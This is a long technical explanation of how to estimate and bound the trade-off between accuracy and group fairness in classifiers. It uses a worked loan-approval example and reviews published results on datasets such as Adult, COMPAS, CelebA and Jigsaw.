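Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, even when probabilities aren't evenly spread, each equal reduction in the gap raises the lowest achievable error rate by at least as much as the one before. The result covers a family of measures that includes the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps. To see why it holds, suppose the best rules with gaps of 0.20 and 0.10 both favor group 1. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide which rule to apply, the gap is 0.15 and the error rate is halfway between those of the two rules. The best rule with a gap of 0.15 must do at least as well as this mixture, so going from 0.20 to 0.15 can't add more error than going from 0.15 to 0.10. Menon and Williamson had an earlier version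 of the result, which they note doesn't apply to the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses.

The argument requires the model class to contain the mixture, and restricted classes often don't. If the bank in Population 1 must use one cut-off for everybody, the gap stays at 0.25 until the cut-off passes 0.8, and by then accuracy has dropped from 71.25% to 60%. The first step, from 0.25 to 0.20, therefore lowers accuracy by 12.85 points, while the last, from 0.05 to 0, lowers it by only 2.4. This reverses the usual pattern, and a bank that stopped after seeing the loss from the first step wouldn't learn that later steps reduce accuracy less.

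Even a lottery would be more accurate here than the best common cut-off. If the bank applied a cut-off of 0.5 to a random 40% of applicants and refused the rest unseen, the gap would be 0.10 and accuracy 58.5%, compared with 54.6% for a common cut-off of 0.92. Few lenders would want to use such a policy, but it confirms that the curve's odd shape comes from the restriction on the rules. Neural networks are a restricted class too, so on a curve traced by training them, a further reduction in the gap may sometimes lower accuracy by less than an equal reduction before it.

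Coarse scores produce kinks in the trade-off curve. COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the dataset of the same name, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, so many people share the same estimated risk. Suppose that a large block of loan applicants in group 1 all have a probability of 0.6. Refusing any one of them reduces accuracy by the same amount, so the accuracy lost per unit of fairness stays constant until the bank has refused the whole block, and then it jumps to the level of the next score. To stop partway through, the bank would have to approve some of these people and refuse others with identical features. Zeng and colleagues show that when features are discrete, the best rules do this at random. If the bank does not randomize, it can reach only a handful of separate points, and there may be none near the limit it wants.

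In an artificial example from Menon and Williamson, the features determine the true label with certainty, so there are no borderline cases. Every reversed decision is a full error, and the loss of accuracy grows in a straight line as the requirement tightens. The curve also has a flat stretch, where a requirement does not reduce accuracy because the most accurate rule already meets it. In Population 1, this is true of any limit of 0.25 or more. Menon and Williamson found that the flat stretch is longer when the features that predict the label are less informative about group membership.

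### Costs measured on real datasets

Taufiq and colleagues found that the CelebA curve is steep above 90% accuracy, so a model at the top of the accuracy range could remove much of its demographic parity gap by giving up a little accuracy. Further reductions of the same size would require giving up more. The curves for Adult and COMPAS are gradual, so the accuracy lost for each unit of fairness is more even. The contrast between Jigsaw and COMPAS near zero violation is in the total accuracy lost.

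The part of a curve where extra fairness reduces accuracy only slightly can also be the hardest to measure. On Jigsaw, the results of the competing training methods that Taufiq and colleagues tried became much more erratic as accuracy increased, and a slope calculated from two noisy points is noisier than either point.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained the same small neural network on several datasets while raising λ step by step from zero. They measured fairness as the average prediction for the disadvantaged group divided by the average for the other group, so a ratio of 1 means equality. The table gives the ratios at λ = 0 for the four versions of this measure that ignore the true label.

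| Dataset and task | Groups | Accuracy at λ = 0 | Ratio at λ = 0 | Accuracy as λ rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | women and men | 84.89% | 0.46 to 0.49 | stable at first, then clear losses |
| MEPS, a US health survey: ten or more medical visits in a year | non-White and White | about 86.6% | 0.50 to 0.56 | a slight rise, then clear losses |
| German Credit: creditworthy or not | younger and older than 25 | about 80% | 0.57 to 0.71 | erratic, with a downward trend |

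Adult and MEPS follow the pattern of Population 1, where early reductions lose little accuracy and later ones lose more. The slight rise in accuracy on MEPS can't be part of a true trade-off curve, because no requirement can improve on the most accurate rule available. Either the network trained without a penalty wasn't the most accurate one possible, or the rise is noise. German Credit has only 1,000 cases. If a fifth of them were set aside for testing, a single applicant would account for half a point of accuracy, as much as Population 1 loses in the whole move from 0.25 to 0.10. Rahman and colleagues also found that measures that started further from equality lost more accuracy on the way there, which matches the difference in total accuracy lost between Populations 1 and 2.

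Rahman and colleagues also tested their network on COMPAS, where it was about 96.6% accurate without any penalty. The COMPAS models that Taufiq and colleagues plot are around 65% accurate, so the network's inputs may have revealed the outcome, and Rahman and colleagues' COMPAS results are best ignored.

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) compares datasets using models that predict a number, with each dataset's starting unfairness set to 1. Its "price of fairness" is the total relative increase in squared error when unfairness must fall to a given fraction of its starting value. This price stayed low on COMPAS and on a dataset of criminal sentences, and rose steadily on datasets about law students and about crime in different communities. On a dataset of loan defaults, it rose substantially for measures that compare groups but stayed fairly stable for one that compares similar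 individuals. Fairness on COMPAS appears to require a small loss of accuracy here but a large one in the work of Taufiq and colleagues. These results don't contradict each other, because the two papers used different tasks and measures, but they show that a claim about how much accuracy a dataset loses to fairness means little unless it specifies both.

### From accuracy to people

A marginal cost is easier to judge as a number of wrong decisions. At a marginal cost of λ, reducing the gap by 0.01 adds about 100λ wrong decisions per 10,000 people. For a bank with a gap of 0.10, this reduction adds about six wrong decisions per 10,000 people in Population 1 and 17 in Population 2. The whole move to parity in Population 1 adds 125.

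The 125 additional errors are a net figure. Out of 10,000 applicants, 1,250 get a different decision. The bank newly refuses 625 people in group 1, of whom about 344 would have repaid, and newly approves 625 in group 2, of whom about 281 will repay. Many of these changes correct earlier errors, which offsets all but 125 of the new errors.

Accuracy also weights every error equally. Suppose the bank in Population 1 wants parity but will change the cut-off for only one group. It can raise group 1's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 or lower group 2's from 0.5 to 0.3. Both policies have a gap of zero and an accuracy of 68.75%. Suppose also that a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan.

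| Per 10,000 applicants | Raise group 1's cut-off to 0.7 | Lower group 2's cut-off to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new decision | 1,250 newly refused | 1,250 newly approved |
| Would repay | 750 | 500 |
| Would default | 500 | 750 |
| Change in profit, counting one repaid loan as 1 | +1,250 | −2,500 |

The two policies reduce accuracy by the same amount but have opposite effects on the bank's profit. One takes loans away from 750 people who would have repaid them, yet makes the bank richer. The other gives loans to 500 people who repay and 750 who default, which makes the bank poorer. A cut-off of 0.5 was never the bank's best choice, since with these stakes a loan breaks even only at a repayment probability of 0.8. Menon and Williamson's analysis covers this case because it measures distances from the cut-off that the costs imply. The decisions that cost the bank little to reverse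 are then those near 0.8.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) measured the cost in crimes. It studied pretrial detention using records of 3,377 people from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS dataset. In its model, detaining someone is worthwhile if the chance of preventing a violent crime exceeds the cost of detention, expressed in crimes. To avoid estimating that cost, the study compared only rules that detain 30% of defendants. The safest of these applied the same risk cut-off to everyone and detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%.

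| Requirement | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

With equal detention rates, 510 out of every 10,000 defendants are jailed in place of 510 others whom the model rates as higher risk. These figures are totals for exact parity. For each of the first two requirements, dividing the increase in violent crime by the gap removed (22 and 18 percentage points) gives an average of about 0.4% more violent crime per point. If the marginal loss rises as it does in Population 1, the first few points would add much less crime than that and the last few would add more, so a partial requirement might be acceptable to someone who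 rejects full parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only immediate effects. It also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and a day in jail as equally harmful for everyone, and it relies on arrests to identify who committed a crime.

Overall accuracy can also hide a loss that falls mainly on one group. Suppose group 2 makes up only 20% of Population 1. Its cut-off then has to move to 0.34, four times as far as group 1's, which moves to 0.54. Parity now lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points, less than the 1.25 points with equal groups, but it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points in group 2 and 0.2 in group 1. A fifth of group 2 receives loans that the bank would otherwise have refused, and 58% of these borrowers will default. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, prefer to maximize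 balanced accuracy, the plain average of the groups' accuracies, which falls by 1.7 points here.

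## Estimating the curve for one dataset

The curves for Populations 1 and 2 came from formulas, which required knowing the exact distribution of repayment probabilities in each group. A real bank has only a file of past applicants. To estimate its curve, it usually has to train classifiers and measure their accuracy and fairness.

### Replacing step functions with a smooth penalty

A neural network turns an applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5. The score depends on the network's parameters, numbers that training adjusts. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the result, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the result.

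Gradient descent doesn't work on accuracy or the fairness violation, because both are step functions of the parameters. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction to follow. Suppose a small change in one parameter raises an applicant's score from 0.430 to 0.431. The bank still refuses the applicant, so accuracy and the fairness violation stay the same. They change only when a score crosses 0.5. For the bank with 200 applicants, one crossing changes accuracy by half a percentage point and one group's approval rate by a full point.

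Taufiq and colleagues therefore minimize a smooth substitute. For demographic parity it is

average cross-entropy + λ × |average score in group 1 − average score in group 2|

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label, so any change in a score now changes the total. For equal opportunity, the two averages cover only people whose true label is positive. For equalized odds, the penalty adds a second difference for people whose true label is negative.

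The substitute can be far from the real gap. If everyone in group 1 scores 0.51 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but the demographic parity gap is 1. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.55, the averages differ by 0.40, but the bank approves everybody and the gap is 0. The bank therefore has to measure each trained model's actual accuracy and gap on data it kept out of training. If training with the substitute produced models with worse trade-offs than the best achievable, the measured points will tend to lie above the true curve.

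### One model for each value of λ

The straightforward way to trace the curve is to choose values of λ, train a separate model from scratch for each, and plot the results. A model can be dropped if another is both more accurate and fairer. Taufiq and colleagues trained about 40 models per curve this way, with λ between 0 and 10. They note that a good approximation can take hundreds or even thousands of models.

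A poor choice of λ values can waste most of these models. If the training objective were the error rate plus λ times the gap itself, the whole move to parity in Population 1 would happen between λ = 0 and λ = 0.10. Of 40 values spaced evenly from 0 to 10, only λ = 0 would fall below 0.10. If the bank spaced them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10 instead, about ten would fall between 0.01 and 0.10, where the gap drops from 0.225 to 0. But the bank doesn't know the useful range in advance, so it may need a second round of training.

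Minimizing a weighted sum can also miss part of the curve, however many values of λ the bank tries. Suppose the bank in Population 1 must use one cut-off for everybody. When λ is below 0.85, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the lowest sum, with an error rate of 28.75% and a gap of 0.25. When λ is above 0.85, refusing everyone or approving everyone gives the lowest sum, with an error rate of 50% and no gap. The cut-off of 0.92 is on the curve, with a gap of 0.10 and an error rate of 45.4%, but it never gives the lowest sum. To find it, the bank would have to limit the gap directly instead of weighting it.

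### One model for all values of λ

To avoid training 40 models, Taufiq and colleagues adapted a technique from 2020 called You Only Train Once, or YOTO. It trains a single model that can behave like any of the 40:

1. The model takes λ as an input, alongside the applicant's features.
2. Training works through the data in small batches. For each batch, the program draws a new λ at random between 0.000001 and 10. It draws on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 1 and 10.
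3. Two small networks take λ and return a scale and a shift for each of the model's internal features, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to a score. The model multiplies each feature by its scale and adds its shift. For example, if a feature has the value 2, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3 turn it into 1.3. This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM.
4. The program calculates the penalized loss with the λ it drew, and adjusts the parameters of the main model and the small networks together.
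5. After training, the bank runs its held-out data through the model at many values of λ and plots the accuracy and gap at each. This needs no further training.

The inventors of YOTO proved that one such model can do as well as separately trained ones if it has enough capacity, meaning that it is flexible enough to represent the best model for every λ at once. Improving such a model at one λ needn't make it worse at any other, so minimizing the average loss also minimizes the loss at practically every λ. A model with too little capacity has to trade off performance at some values of λ against performance at others. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether a model has enough capacity, but they found that the single model's curves generally agreed with those of separately trained models.

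The design used for Adult and COMPAS limits how much the model can change with λ. The main model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features into one score, and λ only scales and shifts that score. As long as the scale is positive, every setting of λ ranks people in the same order. Changing λ therefore only moves the cut-off along that ranking, whereas separately trained models can weight the features differently for each λ. This may be why, when Taufiq and colleagues trained two ordinary models per curve as a check, they had to correct for a shortfall in the single model on two of the 12 curves, both on Adult.

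They also tested the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the true curve, and the single model followed it very closely. However, this data had only one feature, and they calculated the true curve from rules with a single cut-off on that feature. A scaled and shifted logistic regression can represent exactly those rules, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method works in harder cases.

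The models for images and text are more flexible. On CelebA, λ modifies several layers of an image network, and on Jigsaw it modifies the 768 numbers that BERT, a pretrained language model, uses to summarize each comment.

Averaged over the datasets, the single model took about 105 minutes to train, while the plain method took about 100 minutes for each of 40 models, or nearly three days in total. Training two ordinary models as a check brings the single-model approach to about 305 minutes, a thirteenth of the plain method's time.

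| | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model for all values of λ | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 90 minutes | 320 minutes |
| One ordinary model | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 minutes | 310 minutes |
| 40 ordinary models | 2.7 hours | 2 hours | 53 hours | 207 hours |

The single model is most useful for large networks. For a small table of loan records, the plain method takes only an afternoon and doesn't depend on the capacity condition.

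### Moving the cut-offs of one trained model

Another approach is to train one model for accuracy alone and then give each group its own cut-off. If the model's scores were the true probabilities, this would trace the exact curve for rules that may use group membership. Many researchers assumed that with imperfect scores, this approach would do worse than methods that build fairness into training.

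Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this assumption with 11,000 models. They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually adjusted cut-offs until the groups' error rates were exactly equal, then compared the result with methods that left some disparity. They also compared methods that started from different underlying models, so one method could outperform another just because its underlying model produced better scores.

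To fix the second flaw, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". They take a model that someone trained to be fair and choose the group-specific cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good its scores are. The full procedure on each dataset was:

1. Train 1,000 models, from 20 combinations of model type and fairness method (or none) with 50 random settings each.
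2. Unprocess all 1,000 on validation data and pick the most accurate one.
3. Adjust that model's cut-offs for each permitted violation, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

The study measured fairness by equalized odds, using the larger of the two differences. It covered 11 scenarios on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. Five datasets came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or health coverage, and the sixth was the MEPS health survey. In every scenario, the curve from the most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

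On all five census tasks, the chosen model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. On three of the five, it was trained with a fairness method, so these methods sometimes helped by producing better scores. But fairness training can be slow, since exponentiated gradient, a popular method, took about ten times as long as training the basic model.

Equalized odds constrains both the approval rate among defaulters and the approval rate among repayers, so adjusting one cut-off per group is not enough. Each cut-off gives a pair of these rates for its group, and by choosing at random between two cut-offs, the bank can reach any pair on the straight line between theirs. The bank needs to choose one pair for each group to maximize overall accuracy while keeping the difference between groups in each rate within the limit. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates,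 so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Exact parity can force the bank to make some decisions at random, but in an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a violation of 0.05 made this unnecessary.

Taufiq and colleagues got worse results from cut-off adjustment. They tested RTO, a method that adjusts a trained model's decisions, and many of its results lay well above their curve. RTO was also slower than the single model. It took about 95 minutes for training and another ten for each of 40 limits, whereas simpler adjustment methods need a fraction of a second per limit. These results are compatible with Cruz and Hardt's, because cut-off adjustment is only as good as the scores it starts from. Cruz and Hardt picked the best of 1,000 models on large tables, where they think the scores were probably close to the true probabilities, and they didn't test images or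 text.

### Training a model for later adjustment

A bank may also want to change its limit after it has put a model into use, for example because a regulator has tightened the rules. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, train a model for this situation. As in ordinary cut-off adjustment, the bank searches for the cut-offs that meet its new limit without retraining the model. But here, training shapes the scores so that the bank recovers as much accuracy as possible when it loosens the limit.

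In Population 1, exact parity requires a cut-off of 0.60 in group 1. If the bank then loosens its limit, it lowers this cut-off toward 0.50, first approving the people just below 0.60 because refusing them reduced accuracy the most. If more of the people between 0.50 and 0.60 had scores close to 0.60, a slightly looser limit would recover more accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the network's earlier layers to push scores in this range toward the cut-off for exact parity, while also penalizing inaccurate predictions. This can only help when the original scores are imperfect, because no rule based on the same information can beat the right cut-offs on the true probabilities.

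They compared the methods on demographic parity using hypervolume, which is roughly the area of the graph between a method's results and a corner with low accuracy and high unfairness, so higher is better. UTKFace is a set of face photographs, and the task is to predict whether the person is at least 30.

| | Single model (YOTO) | Ordinary cut-off adjustment | Sakata and Fukuchi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
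| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The single model came last on all four datasets, which suggests that its curve can lie noticeably above the true one. Sakata and Fukuchi point to its need for capacity, since in the original YOTO experiments a network typically had to be about twice as wide to match separately trained models. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because they kept the model version with the highest hypervolume on validation data for the two cut-off methods and the version with the lowest loss for YOTO. On Adult, the advantage of their own method over ordinary cut-off adjustment is smaller than the variation between runs.

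Sakata and Fukuchi's method took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train as ordinary cut-off adjustment. On CelebA, training took about 50 minutes instead of 30, and finding new cut-offs then took 0.05 seconds. FairBiNN had a higher average hypervolume on UTKFace and COMPAS, but it needs a new model for every point on the curve. Sakata and Fukuchi's method handles only two groups and two classes, and it doesn't yet cover equalized odds.

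### Estimating the limit from probabilities

Sharma and colleagues estimate the best possible curve without training a fair classifier. For each person, they need only the group and a "soft label", the probability that the true label is positive. If the bank approves someone with a 0.7 probability of repaying, the expected number of errors is 0.3. If the bank refuses that person, the expected number is 0.7. Averaging these numbers over everyone gives the error rate of any pair of cut-offs.

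The formulas for the best cut-offs contain the unknown multiplier λ. Sharma and colleagues prove that for demographic parity, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, so they can find the value for exact parity by bisection, halving the range at each step. In Population 1 each group's share is 0.5, so the search starts in the middle of the range from 0 to 0.5:

| λ | Cut-offs for groups 1 and 2 | Approval rate in group 1 minus group 2 | Accuracy | Next step |
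|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.375 | 63.4% | lower λ |
| 0.125 | 0.625 and 0.375 | −0.063 | 69.3% | lower λ |
| 0.0625 | 0.563 and 0.438 | 0.094 | 70.8% | raise λ |
| 0.09375 | 0.594 and 0.406 | 0.016 | 70.2% | raise λ |

The search converges on λ = 0.10, where the gap is zero. The trials with a positive difference are also points on the curve, but most of them are close to exact parity, so a bank interested in a limit of 0.15 would do better to try evenly spaced values of λ. With real data, Sharma and colleagues use one part of the sample to estimate the group shares, which determine the cut-offs, and the other part to estimate the error rate and the gap.

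The probabilities are hard to get because no standard fairness dataset includes them. Sharma and colleagues therefore adapted a set of images, each labeled by about 50 people, and used the share of people who chose a label as its probability. For Adult, they took probabilities from a logistic regression. They then compared their estimate with four methods, including exponentiated gradient. Averaged over five runs, their curve had a lower error rate at the same level of unfairness than every method except MIFPO, and it varied least between runs. MIFPO solves a substitute problem that yields its own lower bound, which Sharma and colleagues argue isn't the true limit.

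A correct estimate of the limit should lie below the competitors, but overconfident probabilities would also produce a curve there. If a model gives each person in a group a 0.9 probability of repaying and only 80% do, the estimate counts a 10% error rate among them instead of 20%. The guarantees of Sharma and colleagues assume exact probabilities, which a logistic regression doesn't provide. The Adult result therefore shows that the method gives stable and plausible answers with imperfect inputs, but it doesn't rule out a better classifier.

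### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in whether the bank could use the classifiers on the resulting curve.

| Method | Computing | Data | Use of the sensitive attribute | Classifiers the bank could use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for each λ | about 40 training runs | features, labels and groups | in training and testing; optional for decisions | yes, one per point |
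| One model for all values of λ | one training run, perhaps with a larger network | features, labels and groups | in training and testing; optional for decisions | yes, by fixing λ |
| Cut-off adjustment | one training run, then a quick search for each limit | features, labels and groups | for every decision | yes, if separate cut-offs are legal |
| Sakata and Fukuchi's method | one training run, up to 1.7 times as long | features, labels and two groups | for every decision | yes, if separate cut-offs are legal |
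| Soft labels | almost none, once the probabilities exist | probabilities and groups | for everyone in the sample | no, only an estimate of the limit |

For a bank that has a large table of loan records and is allowed to use group membership in its decisions, cut-off adjustment is the natural starting point because it takes little compute and has the strongest evidence on this kind of data. For images or text, the evidence is thinner and more mixed, so it makes sense to try both the single model and cut-off adjustment and keep the lower curve.

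A bank that is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions needs a penalty method that leaves the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs. A curve from cut-off adjustment or soft labels would be misleading because it describes decision rules the bank can't use.

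## How far the estimated curve can be trusted

An estimated curve can be wrong for two reasons. The bank measures each model's accuracy and fairness violation on a sample, so both figures have sampling error. The models may also be worse than the best ones in the model class, which would make the curve too high even if the measurements were perfect. More calibration data (labelled cases kept out of training) reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the error from poorly trained models.

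Taufiq and colleagues give an example of sampling error. They took one model trained on COMPAS, split 2,000 calibration cases at random into two halves, and drew the model's curve on each half. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve lay above the other. An auditor who saw only the curves might have concluded that they came from two different methods, one worse than the other.

### An upper bound from one classifier

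Suppose the bank tests a classifier on 2,000 calibration cases, 1,000 from each group. The classifier is right 71% of the time and approves 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, so its demographic parity gap is 0.12. These figures are enough to put an upper bound on the trade-off curve:

1. Find a number L such that the classifier's true accuracy is at least L, with 97.5% confidence.
2. Find a number U such that its true violation is at most U, with 97.5% confidence.
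3. Each statement fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time.
4. When both hold, the classifier meets an accuracy floor of L with a violation of at most U. The smallest violation achievable at that floor can't be higher, so τ*(L) ≤ U.

The usual way to find L and U is the normal approximation, which treats sampling errors as following a bell curve. The standard errors are

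accuracy: √(0.71 × 0.29/2000) = 0.010

gap: √(0.56 × 0.44/1000 + 0.44 × 0.56/1000) = 0.022

Moving 1.96 standard errors in the unfavorable direction gives L = 0.69 and U = 0.16, so with about 95% confidence, τ*(0.69) is at most 0.16.

The normal approximation works well in large samples but has no guarantee for a sample of a given size. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is guaranteed at any sample size. If n independent values all lie in a range of width r, their average exceeds the true mean by more than r√(ln(40)/(2n)) at most 2.5% of the time, and the same bound applies to falling below it. For accuracy, r is 1 and n is 2,000, so the margin is 0.030. For the gap, Taufiq and colleagues pair each member of one group with a random member of the other and subtract one decision from the other. The differences lie between −1 and 1, so r is 2, n is 1,000 and the margin is 0.086.

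| Method | Accuracy is at least (L) | Gap is at most (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A fourth option is the bootstrap, which resamples the calibration data many times and measures how much the results vary. Like the normal approximation, it is reliable only in large samples. Taufiq and colleagues found that every method except Hoeffding's gave informative bounds with as few as 500 calibration cases on COMPAS and 1,000 on the other datasets.

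The upper bound is valid however badly the bank trained the classifier, but it can be far too high. The classifier in this example has the same accuracy and approval rates as the best rule with a gap of 0.12 in Population 1, where exact parity is possible at any floor up to 70%. The true value of τ*(0.69) is therefore 0, although the bound is 0.16. The bank has to test a fairer model to get a better bound at low floors. A model with 70% accuracy and equal approval rates on the same data would give an upper bound of about 0.05 on τ*(0.68).

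The margins shrink slowly as the sample grows, because they are inversely proportional to the square root of its size. To cut the normal margin on the gap from 0.044 to 0.01, the bank would need about 19,000 people from each group. The pairing method also gives wider margins when one group is small. If only 200 of the 2,000 people belonged to group 2, the bank could form only 200 pairs, and the Hoeffding margin on the gap would rise from 0.09 to 0.19.

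### Why the lower bound needs Δ

The same calculation in the other direction shows that the classifier's accuracy is at most 0.73 and its gap is at least 0.076. But that doesn't make 0.076 a lower bound on the curve, because some other classifier might be just as accurate and fairer. What the bank can conclude is

τ*(0.73) ≥ 0.076 − Δ(h)

Here Δ(h) is the classifier's suboptimality gap, its vertical distance from the curve. The bank doesn't know Δ, and if it did, it would already know a point on the curve.

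If the bank assumes that Δ is zero, more data can make it more confident in a false conclusion. For example, the classifier in Population 1 with 71% accuracy and a gap of 0.20 has a Δ of 0.06. With unlimited calibration data, the bank would measure the classifier's accuracy and gap exactly and wrongly conclude that no model with 71% accuracy can have a gap below 0.20.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training a few ordinary models, each at a randomly chosen value of λ, and comparing them with their single model, which covers all values of λ. If an ordinary model is at least as accurate as some point on the single model's curve and has a smaller violation, the difference in violation is evidence of a shortfall in the curve. They take the largest such difference as Δ and lower the whole bound by that amount. If no ordinary model beats the curve, they leave the bound unchanged.

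On Adult, with equalized odds as the measure, 54% of the separately trained models lay below the uncorrected lower bound. Correcting the bound with two extra models brought that share to zero, and using five didn't change it. With demographic parity, the share fell from 25% to zero.

Still, the correction is a guess. The extra models have the same general design, penalty and training data as the single model, so a weakness they all share would go unnoticed. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Δ shrinks toward zero as the training set grows, but only for a classifier with the smallest possible violation on the training data at a given accuracy, which gradient descent on a smooth substitute may not find. The proof also assumes that the curve is never infinitely steep, but Population 1's curve is infinitely steep at its highest accuracy. The 95% confidence level therefore applies to the lower bound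 only if the guess for Δ is large enough.

### What "permissible" means

The two bounds divide the graph into three regions, which Taufiq and colleagues name as follows:

| Region | Position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | above the upper bound | the model class probably contains a model that is at least as accurate and fairer |
| Permissible | between the bounds | the model may be as fair as possible at its accuracy |
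| Unlikely | below the lower bound | few models should land here, and if many do, the lower bound is probably too high |

A model is "permissible" if its violation is close to the smallest achievable at its accuracy, as far as we can tell from the data. The name is misleading because the term has no moral or legal meaning here. In Population 2, the best rule with 71% accuracy would count as permissible, though it has a demographic parity gap of 0.46, which many people would find unacceptable.

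The label also depends on the amount of data. A small calibration set gives wide bounds, so more models fit between them. A lender that wanted a favorable label could get one by supplying fewer cases, so an auditor should check how wide the permissible region is before relying on the label.

### Rating existing methods

Taufiq and colleagues used the regions to rate seven ways of training or adjusting a classifier to make it fair. Adversarial training trains a second network to predict people's groups from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to make those predictions less accurate. The reductions method replaces the fairness problem with a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted errors. KDE-fair makes the violation smooth by estimating the distribution of scores. RTO adjusts the decisions of a trained model. The other three methods use penalties. "Linear" and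 "logsig" each have their own smooth substitute for the violation, while the "separate" models use the same substitute as the single model.

The test covered four datasets and three fairness measures. It used a tenth of each dataset as calibration data and computed the bounds with Bernstein's inequality. The table gives the percentage of each method's results that fell in the suboptimal region. The dataset columns are plain averages over the three measures.

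| Method | Reported overall | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | Jigsaw | Overall under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 45 | 0 | 76 | 76 | 30 | 20 |
| RTO | 35 | 16 | 59 | 43 | 44 | 23 |
| Logsig | 33 | 64 | 66 | 18 | 64 | 25 |
| Reductions | 21 | 22 | 87 | – | – | 18 |
| Linear | 14 | 14 | 50 | 6 | 26 | 11 |
| KDE-fair | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Separate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 2 |

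The single model had no suboptimal results, but its own measurements set the bounds.

The ranking varies a lot between datasets. Adversarial training did badly on Adult and CelebA, but none of its COMPAS results were suboptimal. This may be partly because a tenth of COMPAS is only about 620 people, compared with about 20,000 images for CelebA, so the COMPAS bounds are wider and flag fewer models as suboptimal.

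Some of the overall figures also don't match the detailed ones. For the reductions method, the detailed shares range from 17% to 30% on COMPAS and from 83% to 90% on Adult. Taufiq and colleagues list none for CelebA or Jigsaw. The unweighted average of the listed shares is 55%, but the reported overall figure is 21%. For logsig, the unweighted average is 53% and the reported figure is 33%. A different weighting might explain some of this, but the order of the methods in the upper half of the table is unreliable. KDE-fair and the separate models have low shares by either calculation.

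The last column comes from a stricter test. A rated model's accuracy and violation are also estimates, so a good model can land in the suboptimal region by chance. Taufiq and colleagues therefore take the highest accuracy and lowest violation compatible with each model's results, and call the model suboptimal only if even that combination lies above the upper bound. They describe the results as similar, but the share for adversarial training falls by more than half.

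### A doubtful result on COMPAS

If the lower bounds are right, few models should lie below them. The overall results support this, with at most 3% of any method's models in the unlikely region.

The detailed table for COMPAS with equalized odds and bootstrap bounds looks very different. It shows 80% of the separate models below the lower bound, 17% between the bounds and 3% above, whether zero, two or five extra models were used. These figures can't be right if the correction for Δ worked as described, because the correction lowers the bound when an extra model beats the single model's curve. If 80% of such models lay below the bound, the chance that none of five random ones did would be about 1 in 3,000. The figures also conflict with the statement by Taufiq and colleagues that the single model did better than most of its competitors in this case.

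Only 10% of the separate models lie below the lower Bernstein bound for the same dataset and measure. Bernstein bounds are usually wider than bootstrap bounds, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 80% and 10%. Two columns may have been swapped, in which case the bootstrap figure would be 17%. Even 10% suggests that the lower bound for this curve is slightly too high, or that some models did well on the test data by chance.

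### Choosing a point after seeing the curve

Each 95% statement covers one model that the bank chose without looking at the calibration data. But the bank will probably draw the whole curve, perhaps with 40 values of λ, and pick the point it likes best. That point is more likely than the others to look good by luck.

If the bank's 40 statements were independent and each had a 5% chance of being wrong, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was wrong. The real risk is lower, because the bank tests all 40 models on the same people and their errors tend to go in the same direction. But the chance of error at the point the bank picks is no longer guaranteed to be at most 5%.

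This problem can arise even if the bank fixes its accuracy floor in advance. To bound the curve at a floor of ψ, Taufiq and colleagues use the calibration data to look for a value of λ whose lower bound on accuracy is at least ψ, but their proof covers only a fixed λ.

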